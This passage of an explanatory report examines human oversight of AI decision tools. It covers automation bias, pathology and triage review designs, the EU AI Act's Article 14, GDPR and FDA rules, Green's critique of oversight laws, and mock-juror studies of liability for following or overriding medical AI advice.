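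In the dermatology study, replacing a plain verdict with a language-model explanation added 4.8 points to lay people's gain when the AI was right and 6.5 points to their loss when it was wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the explanation is worth including unless an extra error does more than about seven times as much harm as an extra correct decision does good. That favors explanations for advice to seek care and a plain verdict for advice to stay at home. When the system's confidence is low, it should refer the person to a nurse instead of withholding advice, because people in the finance experiment who didn't feel expert gained nothing when advice was withheld.

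The experiments on explanations and forced reflection involved lay people judging moles and meals. Applying their results to symptoms is an inference, and so is varying the design with the kind of advice. The differences between explanations and plain verdicts were not statistically significant on their own, so the service would need to test its choice before relying on it.

A specialist clinic could use Berger's tree because it has colleagues who can settle disagreements. Figures from the lung pathology trial allow a rough comparison. For every 1,000 cases, the AI would be right on 977. Pathologists who received its advice rejected about 65 of those correct diagnoses and corrected about five of the AI's 23 errors, which left them right on 917. If two pathologists worked without seeing the AI's answers, and the second judged only the cases on which the first and the AI disagreed, they would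 lose about 24 of the AI's correct diagnoses and fix about two of its errors. They would be right on roughly 955 cases, and the design would require about 160 second readings.

This calculation assumes that, among cases the AI got right and among those it got wrong, two pathologists err on the same case no more often than chance would predict. They probably do so more often, so the true figure would be lower. Even on this estimate, the AI alone does better than the tree, and the tree catches fewer of the AI's errors than ordinary advice does. The clinic's reason for choosing the tree would be that it discards less correct advice.

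The pathologists and the AI tended to misread the same slides, so to catch more of the AI's errors, the clinic would need information beyond what the same slide shows. It could order an extra stain or consult the patient's history for the one-third of cases on which the AI is least confident. The lung trial did not test this. The clinic could try it on a random half of these cases and count how many wrong diagnoses the pathologists correct, and how many correct ones they overturn, in each half.

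## Laws that require human oversight

Lawmakers often treat a human check as protection against AI errors. The European Union's AI Act requires one for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into products such as medical devices.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, can build in safeguards or identify measures for the organization that uses it. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

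- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 lets reviewers override the AI but sets no standard for when they should. It mentions over-reliance but not the rejection of correct advice. Awareness of automation bias may also do little to prevent over-reliance, since the physicians in the ChatGPT trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still did worse when it was flawed. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of naming the bias and conclude that effective safeguards will depend on further research into how people work with AI.

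The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If their errors are independent, 4% of false matches will pass both checks, and 19% of true ones will fail at least one. Losing those true matches may be acceptable when a false match could lead to an arrest. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

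None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Harmonised standards, technical documents meant to help companies implement the Act, could specify how to test whether oversight works.

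### Data protection and medical software

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. A decision that a person helps make can fall outside this rule, so whether the rule applies depends largely on what that person has to do.

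In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) reviews the official guidance on human oversight. European data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and the UK regulator said that "rubberstamping" a decision is not enough. Under the guidance, reviewers should have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, and should consider all the relevant information. If they agree with the algorithm too often, the decision may count as solely automated.

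How often people agree with an AI system is a poor test of whether they are reviewing it properly. If a bank's AI system is right about 970 of 1,000 loan applications, a perfect reviewer would override it only 30 times. A reviewer who overrode 150 decisions at random would look more independent, but would correct only four or five errors and spoil about 145 good decisions.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs the law does not count as devices. One condition is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The AI Act requires human oversight in addition to other safeguards, whereas American law can exempt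 software from device regulation partly because professionals can review its advice independently. The exemption therefore depends heavily on whether professionals can judge the advice.

In this non-binding guidance, the FDA reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people lack time to consider other information, so software for time-critical decisions does not qualify for the exemption. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from information such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it does intend to regulate one that predicts heart problems within the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not defined when a decision is time-critical.

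Software that analyzes medical images or advises patients directly also remains a device, so the exemption would not cover most of the radiology and pathology tools in earlier sections. For software that does qualify, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, and a notice when patient information is missing. In its examples, the FDA assumes that the professional has "sufficient time and training" to understand the basis for the advice. Developers may need to test this with users "in some cases".

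The ChatGPT trial suggests that time and training may not be enough, although it did not test whether the information the FDA recommends would have helped the physicians.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official documents on government algorithms. Of these, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasized human discretion, and 7 required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, which they have not been shown to be able to do. In the research Green reviews, people often follow inaccurate recommendations and reject accurate ones, and neither explanations nor training reliably solves the problem.

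Organizations usually adopt an automated system because it does a task better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, and it is part of what makes oversight difficult. Judging whether a prediction is right can also be harder than making one.

Green's other objection is that oversight rules make poor systems seem safe and shift blame to the people who use them. Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed its users, and the police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, a reviewer given 100 matches who rejected 90% of the false ones and kept every true one would still be left with about ten false matches and four true ones. The decision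 to use such a system contributed more to the risk than any one reviewer's carelessness.

Courts have relied on human discretion in a similar way. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out a contradiction in this reasoning, since a tool can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

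The bail judges' overrides support much of this argument. But the loan evaluators improved on their algorithm, and the child welfare workers, whom Green mentions as an exception, noticed many faulty scores. People can sometimes oversee an algorithm well, so the stronger part of Green's argument is that an agency should have to show its own staff can do so before relying on them.

### Appeals, accountability and unusual cases

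Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides raising average accuracy. A person who loses a benefit may be entitled to an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision. Someone also has to handle circumstances the designers did not foresee, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

Appeals can also make the same reviewer more useful. Suppose an algorithm refuses 1,000 claims for a benefit, 50 of them wrongly. A reviewer corrects 60% of wrong refusals but also overturns 20% of correct ones. If 60 people appeal, including 25 whom the algorithm wrongly refused, the results would be:

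| | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer checks all 1,000 refusals | 30 | 190 |
| Reviewer checks the 60 appeals | 15 | 7 |

Appeals help in the second row because appealed cases contain a larger share of errors, not because the reviewer is better at judging them. People who appeal may also supply facts that the algorithm lacked.

However, the other 25 people whom the algorithm wrongly refused get no help. Green objects that a right to human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right. An agency could reduce this problem by explaining each refusal and making appeals easy, or by also checking a random sample of refusals.

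The accountability argument is weaker when the reviewer has little power. A clerk with two minutes per case can sign a decision but cannot fix the algorithm or choose a better one. Green wants the leaders who adopt an algorithm to answer for it as well. Green does not propose removing people from decisions, and would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly or entirely to people.

### What mock jurors punish

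Negligence cases involving medical AI are still too rare to show how courts will treat doctors who follow or reject its advice, so researchers have used hypothetical ones. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version, so the doctor had either followed wrong advice or overridden correct advice.

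Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. The table shows how reasonable each group considered the doctor's decision, on a scale from 1 to 7:

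| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give the larger dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the larger dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

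All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose. That doctor had departed from both the AI's advice and normal practice, so comparing doctors who gave the same dose better isolates the effect of the advice. In 2020, US adults rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it. In 2023, the difference was 0.42 points. Jurors may still favor doctors who follow AI advice, but the 2023 result suggests the preference is much weaker.

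These ratings concern a single cancer case, and the German physicians, who came from academic hospitals, were not necessarily experienced court experts. Participants also judged only cases that ended badly, so the experiments cannot show how people would regard a doctor who rejects wrong advice and gives the right treatment. Such a doctor is unlikely to face a lawsuit.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public that found a larger penalty for radiologists who reject correct AI advice. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Nearly 75% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleeding, compared with about 56% when the case did not mention AI and 50% when the AI had missed the bleeding too.

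These figures allow a rough estimate of the incentive for a radiologist who wants only to avoid losing a lawsuit, assuming that both kinds of error cause equal harm and are equally likely to lead to one. If q is the probability that the AI is wrong, the risk from following it is 0.50q and the risk from overriding it is 0.75(1 − q). Overriding is safer only if q is above 60%, whereas a radiologist who wanted to be right as often as possible would override whenever q was above 50%. The 60% threshold is only an illustration, because jurors might judge unnecessary treatment differently from a missed bleed.

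By discouraging overrides, this incentive could improve decisions where most overrides are mistakes, as in the lung pathology trial. But it would also discourage the corrections that oversight laws are meant to secure, because a reviewer who suspects an error is safer agreeing with the AI.

Information about the AI's mistakes can change jurors' views. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI's all-clears were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

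Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result can also affect how jurors assign blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had first read it without the AI. The mistake and the harm were the same in both versions. Hospitals may therefore have a legal reason to choose a human-first workflow, even though experiments have not found that it reliably improves decisions.

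### Evidence a regulator could ask for

Green proposes that government agencies publicly justify an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the planned oversight works. Developers would test how people use the algorithm, first with lay people and then with the professionals who will work with it. When Green surveyed the policies, none required tests of people and algorithms together.

A regulator could ask an organization to measure, under normal time pressure, what share of the AI's correct advice its actual users reject and what share of the wrong advice they correct. It could also ask how accurate those users are without the AI. Suppose an AI system is right in 98% of cases, and its users reject 3% of its correct advice and correct 40% of its errors. In 1,000 cases, they would correct eight errors and introduce about 29. The regulator could then ask the organization to explain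 why the eight corrections are worth more than the 29 new errors.

This is hard to measure in accurate systems because they make few errors. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, it takes about 5,000 decisions to collect 100 pieces of wrong advice, and even then the estimated share that users correct would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A developer could instead build a test with many of the system's own past errors, then weight the results by how often such errors occur in practice. Frequent errors in a test may make users unusually alert, so a hospital could also mix a few old cases with known outcomes into the ordinary workload.

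Monitoring would need to continue after the system is in use, because people's responses to algorithms can change over time. Green also recommends checking whether overrides differ by race. In a human-first workflow, the organization could also compare the decisions that the AI changed with their eventual outcomes.
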